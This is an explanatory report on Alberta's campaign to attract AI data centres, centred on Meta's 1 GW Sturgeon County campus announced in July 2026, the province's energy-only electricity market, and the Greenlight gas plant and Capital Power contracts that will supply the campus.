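# Alberta's bid to become an AI infrastructure hub after Meta's July 2026 data centre deal

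## Alberta's electricity market and its AI data centre strategy

Since 2024, the government of Alberta, the western Canadian province that produces about 60% of the country's natural gas, has courted developers of artificial intelligence (AI) data centres. In July 2026, Meta chose the province for its first Canadian data centre, a 1 gigawatt (GW) campus in Sturgeon County, north of Edmonton. The deal gives Alberta a very large project and an example to show other companies, but it does not by itself make room on the power grid for the many other developers waiting for capacity.

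A data centre is a building full of servers and network equipment that run services such as email and video streaming. An AI data centre holds thousands of specialised chips that work together as one large computer to train AI models or answer users' questions. These chips use far more electricity than ordinary servers and run around the clock. Cooling has historically taken up to 40% of a data centre's electricity, according to a McKinsey estimate in *By the numbers*, a list of figures on the Government of Alberta's data centre website.

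Load is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), with 1,000 MW to the gigawatt. Edmonton needs about 1.4 GW, according to CTV News' *Meta to build $13B data centre north of Edmonton*. Alberta's record hourly load is 12,785 MW, set on 11 December 2025, and a single 1 GW campus at full power would add about 8% to it. By 30 July 2026, developers had asked to connect about 19,565 MW of new data centre load, roughly one and a half times the record. A request costs far less than a data centre, however, and many of the proposed projects will not be built.

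Alberta's power plants have a combined maximum output of 23,393 MW, but not all of it is available at any one time because plants break down and wind and solar output depends on the weather. During a cold snap in January 2024, demand reached 12,384 MW, a record at the time. Two days later, with the cold continuing and several generators unexpectedly out of service, the grid operator asked Albertans to save power to avoid rolling blackouts.

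Electricity has become the main constraint on where companies build data centres. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total world demand grew 3%, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects their consumption to double by 2030 and that of AI-focused centres to triple. Grid connections are slow, and gas turbines and transformers are scarce. Alberta's technology minister, Nate Glubish, said in BNN Bloomberg's *Alberta pitches cheap natural gas for data centre boom* (2026) that the companies he was talking to cared most about whether power was available and how quickly they could connect. Because data centres deliver their product by fibre optic cable, developers have some freedom to build where the power is, but that freedom is limited. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counted 21 large AI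 data centres under construction in the United States and found 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Meta's site is about 35 km from Edmonton.

### How the electricity market works

In most Canadian provinces, a government-owned utility plans what to build and recovers the cost from its customers. Alberta's government has never owned a utility. Three large utilities supplied most of the province, each in its own territory and at rates a regulator based on its costs, until Alberta opened generation to competition in 2001.

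A company that expects Alberta to need more power now builds a plant with its own money. If it has guessed wrong, its investors, not customers, bear the loss, according to Mondaq's *The Alberta Electricity Market Today*. The market is also "energy-only", meaning that generators earn money for the electricity they supply but not for keeping a plant ready, though they can sell services that keep the grid stable in a separate market. The price of energy therefore has to cover both the fuel and the cost of building the plant.

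The Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), which runs the grid and the wholesale market, sets that price in a few steps. Generators submit offers, each a quantity of power at a price. The AESO ranks the offers from cheapest to dearest, a list it calls the merit order, and works its way up until supply matches demand. The last offer it needs sets the price for that minute. At the end of the hour it averages the 60 one-minute prices, and the result is the pool price, which buyers pay and generators receive. A small example from the AESO's *Determining the Wholesale Market Price for Electricity* (2025) shows the effect, with a running total added here:

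| Offer | Price (C$ per megawatt-hour) | Size (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 4 | 50 | 55 | 135 |
| 5 | 80 | 25 | 160 |

When demand is 80 MW, the third offer sets the price at C$40, and every generator that runs receives C$40, including the one that offered power at C$10. If demand rises by 40 MW, the AESO accepts the fourth offer and every generator receives C$50. The example has no generation left above 160 MW, so the next step is a customer who has volunteered to use less power once the price reaches C$150.

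A large data centre that arrives without new supply pushes the AESO further up this list in every hour of the year, which raises the price for anyone buying at the pool price. A new plant of similar size can cancel much of this effect if it offers its power cheaply enough. In theory, high prices attract such plants without any government policy, but a gas plant takes years to build and a data centre may be ready sooner. When demand is high, some generators offer part of their output at a very high price to recover their investment, which can also raise the pool price. This practice is called economic withholding. The Office of the Utilities Consumer Advocate's *How Alberta's electricity generation market works* describes two temporary regulations that have restrained it since July 2024, with permanent measures to follow in November 2027.

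Customers pay for transmission separately from the power itself. High-voltage lines are a monopoly. The AESO plans them, a few companies own them, and a regulator approves what those companies may charge. The transmission charge makes up about 15% of an average household bill. In 2024 it was between C$23.47 and C$31.02 a month for a home using 600 kilowatt-hours, depending on the service area, according to the Office of the Utilities Consumer Advocate's *Electricity transmission and distribution charges*. Charges for local, lower-voltage lines make up about another 24% of the bill. A large new customer such as a data centre may push up the pool price but lower other customers' transmission charges by taking on a share of the cost of existing lines.

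The Alberta Utilities Commission (AUC), a quasi-judicial regulator, approves power plants and transmission projects and rules on disputes about the market. The AESO decides whether a customer may connect to the transmission system and how much power it may draw. A developer who wants a data centre with its own plant and a grid connection therefore needs the AUC's approval for the plant and the AESO's for the connection. Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta passes data centre bill as debate over electricity costs continues* (2026) reported that Bill 42 passed third reading on 1 December 2026. The bill makes the AUC the main provincial regulator of data centres of 10 MW or more, though much of the detail still depends on regulations.

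The AESO can reject a project, but it applies rules that ministers write, and a government eager for data centres can change them. No minister can order a connection onto the grid, according to the Government of Alberta's *Is Alberta's grid ready?*, and a 2025 amendment spelled out the AESO's authority over large new loads. However, *Data Centre Regulation In Alberta* (2026), by the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, notes that the utilities minister may now regulate data centres' access to the system and even exempt them from parts of the Electric Utilities Act.

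The market is also about to change under a redesign called the Restructured Energy Market. The price that generators receive will vary by location to reflect bottlenecks on the lines. Most consumers will still pay a uniform price, although some large ones may choose the local price. Prices will be able to reach C$3,000 per megawatt-hour when supply is short, according to *Power Perspectives 2026* (2026), a survey of the sector by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. That ought to make owning a power plant more attractive to a data centre, since the plant would protect it from high prices in those hours. The province has also dropped its requirement that the AESO plan a grid free of congestion, and new lines must now bring benefits greater than their cost.

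AESO head Aaron Engen said in March 2026 that the full transition would come in early 2028, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Alberta's New Electricity Framework and Rules*. The AESO's *IT Systems* schedules it for the second quarter of 2028. Developers signing contracts today are doing so before the new market has produced any prices.

### The December 2024 strategy

Alberta launched its AI data centre strategy on 4 December 2024. The Government of Alberta's *AI Data Centre Strategy* (2024), a fact sheet published that month, stated the aim of making the province "the most attractive place" in North America to build such centres. The strategy had three parts: power capacity, sustainable cooling and economic growth. Private companies would supply the electricity, and cooling would rely on cold weather and on technology suited to the water available at each site. The plan for economic growth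 consisted mostly of low taxes and quicker regulation. The most concrete offer was a "concierge" service, a team of officials who help developers find partners and work through the approvals. The province also promised regulatory certainty, but the fact sheet included no target in megawatts or dollars.

The C$100 billion figure attached to the strategy came from Glubish. In Global News' *Alberta minister wants to see $100B in data centre infrastructure*, he hoped to see AI data centres worth that much under construction within five years, and said about a dozen companies were already looking seriously at the province. Others have since restated the goal more loosely. MLT Aikins' *Alberta announces AI Data Centres Strategy*, for example, describes it as attracting C$100 billion of private investment, which is easier to meet if announcements count. Under Glubish's stricter version, Meta's project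 of more than C$13 billion gets Alberta a little over an eighth of the way, with three of the five years left.

The pitch has shifted since then. In December 2024 Glubish emphasized off-grid data centres, which would buy power directly from a private generator and so pose "no risk to the grid". Meta's campus instead pairs a new gas plant with a large grid connection. When the strategy came out, the Royal Bank of Canada's Climate Action Institute counted 6.5 GW of Alberta data centre projects under regulatory review. By the summer of 2026, connection requests to the AESO, a somewhat different measure, totalled three times that capacity.

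In its announcement of the Meta deal, *Meta makes historic investment in Alberta* (2026), the Government of Alberta said that it had written clear rules for large AI data centres "before opening the door to investment". But Glubish was already courting technology companies in Silicon Valley in 2024, and the regulation that gives priority to data centres with their own generation took effect only in June 2026, a month before Meta's announcement.

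### Which advantages belong to Alberta

The Government of Alberta's *Alberta’s AI data centres* lists energy, climate, people and rules as the province's four main advantages. It says "no other place can copy" them, but most of them look less exclusive than that.

Alberta's cold climate can reduce the electricity data centres need for cooling, because they can use outside air instead. Yize Chen, an engineering professor at the University of Alberta, noted this when Meta announced its plans. The climate gives Alberta an advantage over Texas or Arizona, but little over Quebec and most of the rest of Canada, which are also cold.

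Edmonton's strength in AI research is harder to reproduce. Richard Sutton, a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, is based at the University of Alberta and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. It is less clear that this research strength attracts data centres, because researchers can use computers thousands of kilometres away and even a very large data centre campus has only hundreds of permanent staff. When Glubish described what developers ask about, he talked about power.

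Gas sets Alberta apart within Canada. Producers in the west of the country have had a glut for years and have at times paid customers to take their gas. Gas gives Alberta less of an advantage over the United States, where developers have 47 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres proposed or in development, by Kauf's count. Turbines are also scarcer than fuel at the moment, and Alberta developers have to wait for them like developers elsewhere.

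Relying on gas also increases emissions. Alberta's grid emits almost five times as much per unit of electricity as the national average, according to York University research cited by BNN Bloomberg, while Quebec can offer hydroelectric power to companies with climate targets. Glubish responded that developers put availability and speed first, and that carbon capture might help them later.

The government calls data centres "digital refineries" that turn gas into something much more valuable. It cites an estimate by the energy economist Peter Tertzakian that C$2 of gas becomes about C$2,100 of AI output. That C$2,100 also has to pay for the chips, buildings and software, so the multiple is a poor guide to what Alberta earns. The province acknowledges that Meta will keep the value of the computing, while Alberta earns money from the gas, the electricity and the infrastructure that delivers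 them.

The province describes its open power market as the only deregulated, energy-only one in Canada. Those qualifiers matter because Ontario and numerous regions elsewhere in the world also have restructured markets, as *Simplified versus integrated market designs*, a review in *Energy Regulation Quarterly*, points out. A developer in Alberta can find a private partner, build a plant and sell any surplus into the pool, subject to approval by the AESO and the AUC, whereas a developer in a province with a dominant public utility generally depends on that utility's plans and spare capacity.

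Alberta's electricity market lets anyone propose a plant, which may be the main reason the province accounts for more than 90% of the data centre capacity planned in Canada, a share reported by the law firm Lawson Lundell. Planned capacity is also a weak measure of success, because such a market will attract many proposals. American states offer better tax incentives and are closer to most customers. The Government of Alberta's current guidance, *AI data centres in Alberta*, is more cautious than the province's advertising. It says Alberta's advantages "create interest" but do not guarantee that every proposal will go ahead.

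## Meta's data centre in Sturgeon County

Alberta officials first met Meta at its Silicon Valley headquarters about two years before the July 2026 announcement. Glubish recalled that the executives "had not yet heard of Alberta" (Potkins, 2026, *Meta to spend $13B on sprawling Alberta data-centre complex*). Meta kept its interest in the province private for most of those two years.

### How the deal came about

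In February 2025 two Calgary companies, Pembina Pipeline and the power developer Kineticor, announced a joint venture to build a large gas-fired plant, the Greenlight Electricity Centre. They chose the Industrial Heartland, a zone of refineries and petrochemical plants that includes part of Sturgeon County, and said the plant could serve a data centre next door or feed the grid. On 3 October 2025 the business news site The Logic identified Meta as the likely customer. *Meta, Pembina near deal to build massive Alberta AI data centre* (Snyder, 2025) cited three unnamed sources who said Pembina was close to a deal with Meta, though the parties were still working out the terms. Three days later the partners said they had reserved two turbines and conditionally sold C$190 million of land in connection with the project, according to *Pembina advances power generation project near Edmonton* (Snyder,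 2025).

In January 2026, TD Securities analyst Michael Elias wrote that Meta planned a data centre of more than 1 GW at Edmonton that could grow to as much as 6 GW (Varcoe, 2026, *Data Centre Progress in Alberta Set to Speed Up*). In January or early February, Meta's in-house lobbyists registered to discuss "Alberta's policy framework for the development of infrastructure related to artificial intelligence", parts of which the province was still writing. BetaKit's *Why Alberta’s data centre strategy is drawing the attention of tech giants* treated the filing as a sign that Meta might build in Alberta. The filing gives only the subject of the lobbying and does not show what Meta asked for or whether it got it.

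In May 2026 Sturgeon County issued a permit to level the site, and crews began the work, according to the Government of Alberta's list of major projects. In June the provincial cabinet passed an order that let a little-known company acquire land in the county for a gas plant to run "an adjacent data centre". Greenlight's investors committed to the plant on 2 July without naming their customer. Meta confirmed its role on 8 July, when its executives announced the project in Calgary with Premier Danielle Smith, and the partners broke ground the same day.

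Work on the site had therefore begun before residents knew for certain whose data centre it was. Mayor Alanna Hnatiw said the public had its chance to comment when the county added data centres to its zoning bylaw in 2022 and when it permitted them as an industrial use in 2025 (Swensrude, 2026, *Sturgeon County residents call for transparency on data centres*). Both decisions concerned a type of land use, and Meta had not confirmed its involvement when either was made. The nearest property is a farm about 1.2 km from the site's address, and the nearest residential community is about 4.3 km away.

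### The terms

Meta (2026) set out most of the terms in its announcement. *Meta to spend $13-billion to build AI data centre in Alberta* (Castaldo, 2026) attributes the size of the site to a company spokesperson and the opening date, two to three years away, to Meta. The Government of Alberta's published list of terms differs in a few places.

| Term | Meta | Government of Alberta |
|---|---|---|
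| Investment | More than C$13 billion | More than C$13 billion, excluding AI chips and the power plant |
| Power demand | 1 GW | 1.8 GW at full build-out |
| Site | 1,750 acres | 1,750 acres, with about 2.9 million square feet of floor space |
| Construction workers at the peak | About 3,000 | More than 3,000 |
| Permanent jobs | More than 300 | 300 |
| Local roads and water works | About C$60 million | About C$60 million |
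| Completion | Operating in two to three years | Construction through 2029 |

Meta's written announcement covers only the first gigawatt. *Meta to build US$9bil Alberta DC, its first in Canada* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Star, said Meta would build a data centre that could reach 1.8 GW. Potkins attributed that figure to Alberta officials and industry watchers, who based it on the power plant's potential size, and noted that Meta declined to give a timeline. The province gives 1,800 MW in one place as the electricity the campus would draw and in another as the generation on the site. These quantities differ because the campus will also have a 970 MW grid connection. The expansion is best treated as an option that Meta has not promised to use.

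The site is also much larger than its buildings. The planned floor space is about 2.9 million square feet, less than 4% of the 1,750-acre site (about 7 square kilometres). Reports compared the campus to 33 Canadian football fields, but that area, including end zones, matches the floor space alone. Some of the remaining land will hold roads, electrical equipment and cooling units, and there is plenty of room for more buildings.

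The data centre is expected to open two to three years after the announcement, between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The power plant meant to supply it is due in the second half of 2030, so the data centre would rely on its grid connection for at least a year.

The Alberta campus is Meta's 33rd data centre and its largest outside the United States. Meta had already announced a 5 GW data centre in Louisiana and a 1 GW one in Ohio. According to Castaldo, the company expects capital spending of US$125 billion to US$145 billion in 2026 alone. The Alberta campus's stated cost, spread over several years, is roughly 7% of that.

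### What the C$13 billion covers

News reports have put the project's cost at US$9 billion, $10 billion and C$13 billion. The first and last figures are the same sum in different currencies. Reuters converted C$13 billion to US$9.17 billion, while AI Magazine's *How Meta's First Canadian Date Centre Catalyses AI Progress* used another exchange rate and gave US$9.36 billion. Djuric (2026) gave the $10 billion figure in *Meta to invest $10B in Alberta data center* without explaining it. At the Reuters rate, US$10 billion would be about C$14.2 billion. That is compatible with "more than C$13 billion", but Meta's announcement contains no such number, and the $10 billion figure may be a loose rounding.

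A much larger uncertainty is whether Meta's figure includes the servers, which Meta has not specified. The province says the figure excludes the AI chips and cites Meta's announcement, but the announcement contains nothing about this.

Outside estimates suggest that the province is right. Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy research firm Enverus, told Varcoe that a 1 GW AI data centre typically costs about US$60 billion, or C$85 billion at the Reuters rate. Meta's C$13 billion is about 15% of that. The Calgary investment firm Peters & Co. estimated that Greenlight and another proposed Alberta development, with a combined demand of 2.6 GW, could require almost C$200 billion. Chips bought overseas would account for more than half, while direct investment in Alberta could exceed C$50 billion, or about C$19 billion per gigawatt. Meta's spending and the C$4.6 billion power plant come to a similar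 C$17.6 billion for the first gigawatt. Meta's figure therefore probably covers the buildings, electrical systems and cooling, but few or none of the chips.

How the investment is counted also changes how far the deal takes Alberta towards Glubish's C$100 billion goal. Meta's stated sum is about an eighth of it, but Kearl, whose estimate includes chips, said a 900 MW project would get the province "a good 75 per cent of the way". Both calculations are defensible, but Kearl's is higher mainly because it counts equipment that other countries make and that Meta will have to replace every few years.

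### Jobs

Dividing C$13 billion by 300 permanent jobs gives about C$43 million per job. Adding the chips, at Kearl's typical cost, raises the figure to about C$280 million. Adding the power plant instead, along with the 50 full-time and 100 contractor jobs that provincial minister Dale Nally expects there, lowers it to about C$39 million.

On any of these versions, the campus needs enormous amounts of capital and very few people, so permanent employment cannot be its main benefit to the region. But the ratio of capital to jobs is easy to misuse, because economists usually calculate cost per job to judge public subsidies, and this money is Meta's. The Government of Alberta's *Who benefits from data centre development?* states that the province is contributing no grant, guarantee or discounted power. The government describes the positions as well-paid work for technicians, network engineers,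 electricians, and security and facilities staff, and calls 300 of them at no cost to taxpayers "a clear win". The ratio also leaves out suppliers, construction workers and the C$250 million a year that the province expects Albertans to receive from the project.

Alberta gave the project scarce grid capacity. The campus will provide roughly one permanent job for every 3 MW of its connection. If another large customer had been ready to use the same capacity, it might have employed more people, and Alberta would have given up those extra jobs by choosing Meta. The job figures alone don't show whether such a customer existed.

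Construction will employ far more people for a shorter time, with a peak of 3,000 workers. Keeping all 3,000 on the site for a full three years would provide 9,000 person-years of work, but the actual number will be lower because crews build up and wind down. The province argues that the permanent jobs are useful partly because they lie outside the oil and gas cycle. They will instead depend on Meta's demand for AI computing, which has a much shorter history.

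### Cooling and water

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a 1 GW campus has to get rid of almost a gigawatt of it continuously. Meta plans to do this with a closed-loop liquid system and dry cooling. Liquid absorbs heat from the chips and carries it through sealed pipes to large outdoor radiators. Fans blow air over the radiators to cool the liquid, and pumps send it back to the chips.

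The system's dry coolers save most of the water. A closed loop keeps the same liquid circulating, but some closed loops pass their heat to a cooling tower, which evaporates water all year. The chip maker Nvidia, in figures the province cites, puts a conventional tower's consumption at 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, which would be about 9.8 million cubic metres a year for 1 GW. Nvidia puts consumption near zero for fully liquid-cooled designs with dry coolers, whose liquid can be as warm as 45°C. A dry cooler can't bring the liquid below the outside air temperature, but liquid at 45°C still sheds heat on a 30°C afternoon.

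Swensrude reports that Katrina Ingram of Ethically Aligned AI pointed out that a closed-loop system uses more energy. Fans have to move a lot of air to remove heat that evaporation would remove with less electricity, although Alberta's long winters reduce the difference. Meta's announcement does not include an estimate of how much electricity the cooling will use.

Gary Demasi, Meta's vice-president for data centre strategy, told the Calgary news conference that the site would use less water than a typical Alberta golf course. Company plans quoted by CTV News project annual use at "less than one typical golf course or a 50 acre canola farm", and w.media's *Meta plans its first AI data center in Alberta, Canada* (2026) reported only the farm comparison. Neither comparison gives a volume in litres.

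A rough calculation suggests that the claim is plausible. If canola takes up about 400 mm of water over a growing season, a reasonable figure for the Prairies, 50 acres would use about 81,000 cubic metres. If 300 employees each used 100 litres a day all year, they would need about 11,000 cubic metres, which leaves a wide margin for fire protection and equipment maintenance, the other two uses Meta lists. With conventional cooling towers, the campus would use about 120 times as much water as the farm, so the comparison holds only if the dry cooling works as Meta describes.

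The farm is still a poor comparison. Canola around Edmonton grows mostly on rain, which would fall on the field whether or not anyone planted it, while a data centre takes its water from a pipe or under a licence. If the comparison counted only water that people supply, an unirrigated farm would use almost none, and Meta could not use less. The golf course is a fairer comparison because golf courses irrigate, but their water use varies with size and weather, and Meta has not said which course it means.

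Both comparisons cover only annual operation, so they exclude water for construction and for the first filling of the loops. They also exclude the water consumed by the power plants that supply the electricity, a use Castaldo noted. Meta has not explained what "equipment maintenance" involves, according to BetaKit's *Meta to build Canada’s largest data centre north of Edmonton*. The same article reported that a Meta-affiliated data centre in Wyoming had flushed bacteria-contaminated wastewater into public sewers that week, so the quality of a site's wastewater can matter as much as the amount of water it takes in. Meta publishes each facility's water withdrawal every year, so its claim about Sturgeon County can be checked once the campus is running.

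### Why Meta chose the site

Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice-president of data centres, said the company selected Sturgeon County for "access to energy and infrastructure", a strong talent base and its community partners, according to Construction Digital's *Meta Begins Constructing its First Canadian AI Data Centre*. Demasi gave nearly the same list in the Government of Alberta's news release. A company could give most of these reasons for almost any site. Demasi was more specific about how Meta came to consider Alberta, crediting Glubish with "putting Alberta on our radar".

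The province gives its own policies more credit. Glubish said the deal happened "by design", after two years in which the government promoted Alberta, built a regulatory framework and helped Meta through the process. Invest Alberta's *Meta makes one of the largest private-sector investments in Canadian history* attributes the decision to energy availability, regulatory certainty, site readiness and infrastructure capacity. Meta's list includes energy and infrastructure but not regulatory certainty.

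Regulatory certainty is unlikely to have first attracted Meta to Alberta, because the rules were still far from settled in October 2025, when the company was close to a deal. Two of Snyder's sources said that the province's new 2% data centre levy had caused an uproar among developers, including Meta, and the government had promised to revise it. Later changes to the rules may have helped keep Meta in Alberta.

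Grid capacity better explains the choice of site within the province. In 2025 the AESO allowed new large customers a total of 1,200 MW, divided it between two projects and gave more than 900 MW to Greenlight's developers. Nobody else in Alberta could offer Meta close to a gigawatt from the grid before new plants were ready. The Heartland also had gas supply, industrial zoning and workers used to very large projects. Hnatiw told Varcoe that the county "didn't even look for data centres" and that site selectors found it. Her account is consistent with a company searching for power and suitable land, and with Glubish having made the introduction.

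Reuters pointed to Alberta's cold climate and to its gas, which sells well below the US benchmark price, as possible reasons Meta preferred the province to sites elsewhere in North America. Meta has not confirmed that either was decisive, and its public statements do not name the places it turned down. BetaKit asked the company why it chose Sturgeon County and had received no answer when it published.

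Meta has promised to match the campus's electricity consumption with purchases of renewable power, but has not said where it will buy that power. Such matching normally means paying for wind or solar power elsewhere while the site runs on whatever its plants and the grid supply, which here is mostly gas. Keith Stewart of Greenpeace Canada told Castaldo that these offsets are "almost always accounting games". Meta also has not said whether the C$60 million of road and water works will mainly serve its campus. If they do, much of that money is an ordinary cost of building there, even though neighbours may also use the roads.

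### Construction to December 2026

Clark Builders and PCL Construction are building the campus through a joint venture called Frost Collective, with support from the engineering firm Stantec and the energy technology company SLB. Invest Alberta describes two phases but gives no date for either. *Construction progress at Meta AI data centre* (Weisberg, 2026) reported on 17 September 2026, about ten weeks after the groundbreaking, that construction was "well underway". This appears to be the latest public account as of early December.

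The project has moved past the stage where most Canadian proposals stop. Castaldo cited figures from Aterio, a Vancouver company that tracks the industry, showing about 70 data centre proposals in Canada since 2024 and only a handful under construction by July 2026. Meta still has about two to three years of building ahead. It can decide later how quickly to install the chips, which are likely to cost several times as much as all the spending it has announced.

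## The Greenlight gas plant and what investors said

Three companies are building the power plant meant to supply Meta's campus and will sell Meta the electricity. On 2 July 2026 they committed to the first phase of the Greenlight Electricity Centre, a 932 MW gas-fired plant that they expect to cost about C$4.6 billion and to start up in the second half of 2030. The fullest public account of the deal is the investment announcement that Pembina (2026) published for its shareholders that day.

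Pembina Pipeline, which processes and ships oil and gas, owns 47.5% of the plant. Morgan Stanley Infrastructure Partners, an investment arm of the American bank, owns another 47.5%, and Kineticor, which came up with the project, owns the remaining 5%. The Morgan Stanley fund joined later by buying out the half-interest of OPTrust, an Ontario pension fund that is also Kineticor's majority shareholder.

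### Design and approvals

The first phase consists of two identical 466 MW units. In each, a natural gas turbine turns a generator, and the turbine's hot exhaust boils water to make steam, which drives a second turbine on the same generator. This combined-cycle design converts 55% to 65% of the fuel's energy into electricity, according to *Greenlight Electricity Centre Project Application to the Alberta Utilities Commission* (Hillson, 2025), which the engineering firm Stantec prepared for the developers. A gas turbine without the steam stage converts closer to 40%. Air-cooled condensers turn the steam back into water for reuse, and Sturgeon County's municipal system will supply any extra water needed.

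The developers applied to build four units, totalling 1,864 MW, in two phases. The Alberta Utilities Commission approved all four on 25 June 2026, a week before the owners committed to the first two. The 1.8 GW figure often cited for the plant comes from that permit, but nobody has yet committed money to the other two units.

Federal approval had come much earlier. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Notice of Early Decision with Reasons* (2025) records a decision on 2 October 2025 that the plant needed no full federal assessment, because existing laws would limit or address any harm within federal jurisdiction. The review took 52 days.

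### Why the figures 932 MW and 970 MW both appear

Meta will have both the plant's 932 MW of generating capacity and the 970 MW that the campus may draw from the grid.

A third figure, 907 MW, comes from Pembina's *PBA Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The company told investors that it had secured a grid allocation of that size and assigned it to a potential customer, whose data centre could then open as early as 2027, before the plant was ready. By July 2026 the allocation was 970 MW. MacPherson's *Temporary Grid Power for Data Centres Will Raise Electricity Bills* lists it alongside 230 MW for TransAlta's Keephills project, and the two add up to the AESO's 1,200 MW limit. Greenlight's earlier 907 MW would have left 63 MW unallocated, which the AESO most likely added to Greenlight's share later.

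The plant and the grid allocation total 1,902 MW, nearly twice what Meta needs for its announced 1 GW campus. The project has both partly because the data centre is due to open before the plant and partly for backup. If one of Greenlight's two units breaks down, the plant's output falls to 466 MW, and a campus running at full power would need more than 500 MW from elsewhere.

The physical layout allows for this. A wiring diagram in the application shows 240-kilovolt lines from the plant's switchyard to both the data centre and the network of AltaLink, one of the owners of Alberta's high-voltage lines. AltaLink will obtain the permits for the connecting line and operate it but does not supply the electricity.

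Greenlight's developers told the AUC in August 2025 that the plant would supply the provincial grid, serving Alberta's general needs as well as data centres. Pembina now calls it a "behind-the-meter" plant, meaning that power goes straight to the customer without crossing the public grid, and the contract dedicates all 932 MW to Meta's campus. Other Albertans therefore can't count on the first phase for extra supply. It helps them mainly by meeting demand that the campus would otherwise place on the grid.

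Mayor Alanna Hnatiw welcomed the investment, saying the new generation would support growth "without increasing demand on Alberta's electricity grid". That is a fair description of the plant alone, but the campus it serves will add demand, especially before the plant opens.

### How the contract divides costs and risks

Pembina's usual business is charging oil and gas producers a fee to use its pipelines and processing plants. Its contract with Meta is a similar arrangement called a tolling agreement, in which the customer pays to use a plant and covers the cost of its fuel. Meta will make capacity payments to have the 932 MW available, and usage-based payments for fuel, operations and maintenance.

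The owners have not published the price, but Pembina's earnings forecast allows a rough estimate. Pembina expects its 47.5% share of the plant to bring in about C$310 million a year in adjusted EBITDA, a measure of earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. That implies about C$650 million a year for the whole plant. If the usage-based payments only cover costs, the capacity payments must be about the same amount, or roughly C$80 for every megawatt-hour the plant could produce at full output.

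Fuel costs much less than the capacity payment. The application puts maximum gas use for all four units at 297,272 gigajoules a day. Two units would use half that, which works out to about 6.6 gigajoules per megawatt-hour. At C$2 a gigajoule, the price the province uses in its illustrations, Meta would pay about C$13 per megawatt-hour for gas, or C$109 million a year at full output. If the gas price doubled, Meta's total cost would rise by only about 14%. The capacity payment is the larger financial risk. If Meta used the plant at half its capability, that payment would come to C$160 for each megawatt-hour it took.

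| Cost or risk | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Gas prices and operating costs | Meta, through usage-based payments |
| Meta needing less power than it contracted for | Mostly Meta, through capacity payments |
| Overruns on the 85% of construction costs under fixed-price contracts | Mainly the contractors |
| Overruns on the other 15%, about C$600 million | The owners, with some cost protections that Pembina does not describe |
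| A late start | Pembina's announcement gives no terms |

The C$4.6 billion consists of about C$4 billion for construction and C$600 million for interest and other financing costs before the plant opens. Aecon, a Canadian builder, and Técnicas Reunidas, a Spanish engineering firm, have agreed to fixed prices for the construction, as has Siemens Energy for the turbines. Costs could still overrun, because contractors can claim more when a design changes or run into financial trouble. But the portion without fixed prices is small, and a 20% overrun on it would add C$120 million, or 3%, to the cost of construction.

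Delay could hurt the owners more. They would owe interest on their loans before the capacity payments began, unless the contract compensates them. Pembina points to the Siemens agreement as protection on delivery dates. Greenlight has reserved space for its gas on TC Energy's Nova pipeline system and on a planned expansion of Pembina's Alliance pipeline, but in July 2026 the expansion still lacked federal approval and a final investment decision. It is due in late 2029, which leaves less than a year of slack if the plant starts in mid-2030. The Nova capacity provides some protection if the expansion is late.

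Lenders are providing about 60% of the money. The owners will spend the borrowed money first, in 2026 and 2027, and put in most of their own from 2028. Pembina is contributing about C$1 billion and receives C$190 million for the land it sold to Meta.

According to the filings, the power plant's owners and lenders put up the capital and share the construction risk with their contractors. Meta repays them gradually, through the contract, once the plant is running. For the plant, this contradicts the Government of Alberta's statement that Meta covered all of the project's costs and bears all of its risk. The statement is closer to accurate if it means only that Alberta's taxpayers did not finance the plant.

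The owners' protection depends on how long Meta has to keep paying. Pembina describes the agreement as long-term but doesn't give the number of years. At C$650 million a year, the plant would take about seven years to earn back its C$4.6 billion cost, before interest and tax. The application assumes an operating life of 30 years, while the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Greenlight Electricity Centre Project* gives at least 40. If Meta's contract ends before the plant closes, the owners will have to renew it, find another customer or sell into the pool at the market price.

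### Capital Power's 250 MW

On the day of Meta's announcement, Capital Power (2026), an Edmonton company that owns power plants across North America, disclosed a contract to supply the campus with 250 MW for more than ten years. It expects supply to begin in the second half of 2028. Meta will again pay for both capacity and energy, but the agreement is not tied to a particular plant, so Capital Power can draw on its whole Alberta fleet.

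Capital Power's *Powering What's Next* (2026) presents the deal as attractive because the customer locks in reliable power at agreed terms and "we convert existing generation into contracted, predictable revenue". The important point for everyone else in Alberta is that this contract does not require a new power plant. Analysts cited by Stockwatch said Capital Power had unused capacity at plants such as Genesee, near Edmonton, which it converted from coal to gas at a cost of C$1.6 billion.

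The contract covers a quarter of the campus's 1 GW. Until Greenlight starts, Meta will have to buy the rest from the pool or from other suppliers. Afterwards the two contracts will total 1,182 MW, somewhat more than the first gigawatt requires. Meta could keep the surplus in reserve or use it toward an expansion.

Capital Power also takes on risk. It said its forecast depends on, among other things, Meta completing the data centre, power, gas and carbon prices, government policy and the availability of its own plants. If a generator with a fixed commitment has plants break down during a shortage, it may have to buy replacement power when the pool price is highest. An earlier memorandum with an unnamed data centre company included a termination fee if the customer withdrew. A source told Stockwatch at the time that this customer was not Meta, so the fee is weak evidence about the July contract.

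Both suppliers rely on Meta's ability to pay. Capital Power gave Meta's credit ratings as AA- from S&P and Aa3 from Moody's, each the fourth-highest grade on the agency's scale. Those ratings measure Meta's ability to repay its debts, not whether its AI spending will be profitable. Meta's ability to pay matters more to the suppliers, provided the contracts require it to keep paying if the campus disappoints.

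### What the deal is worth to the companies

Greenlight will add nothing to Pembina's operating earnings until 2030. In its second-quarter results, Pembina (2026) kept its forecast for 2026 adjusted EBITDA at C$4.35 billion to C$4.55 billion. In November, it raised the bottom of the range to C$4.45 billion for reasons unrelated to Greenlight. Chief executive Scott Burrows attributed most of the third quarter's outperformance to high Asian propane prices, according to CP24's *Pembina Pipeline reports higher Q3 profit amid elevated propane demand in Asia* (2026).

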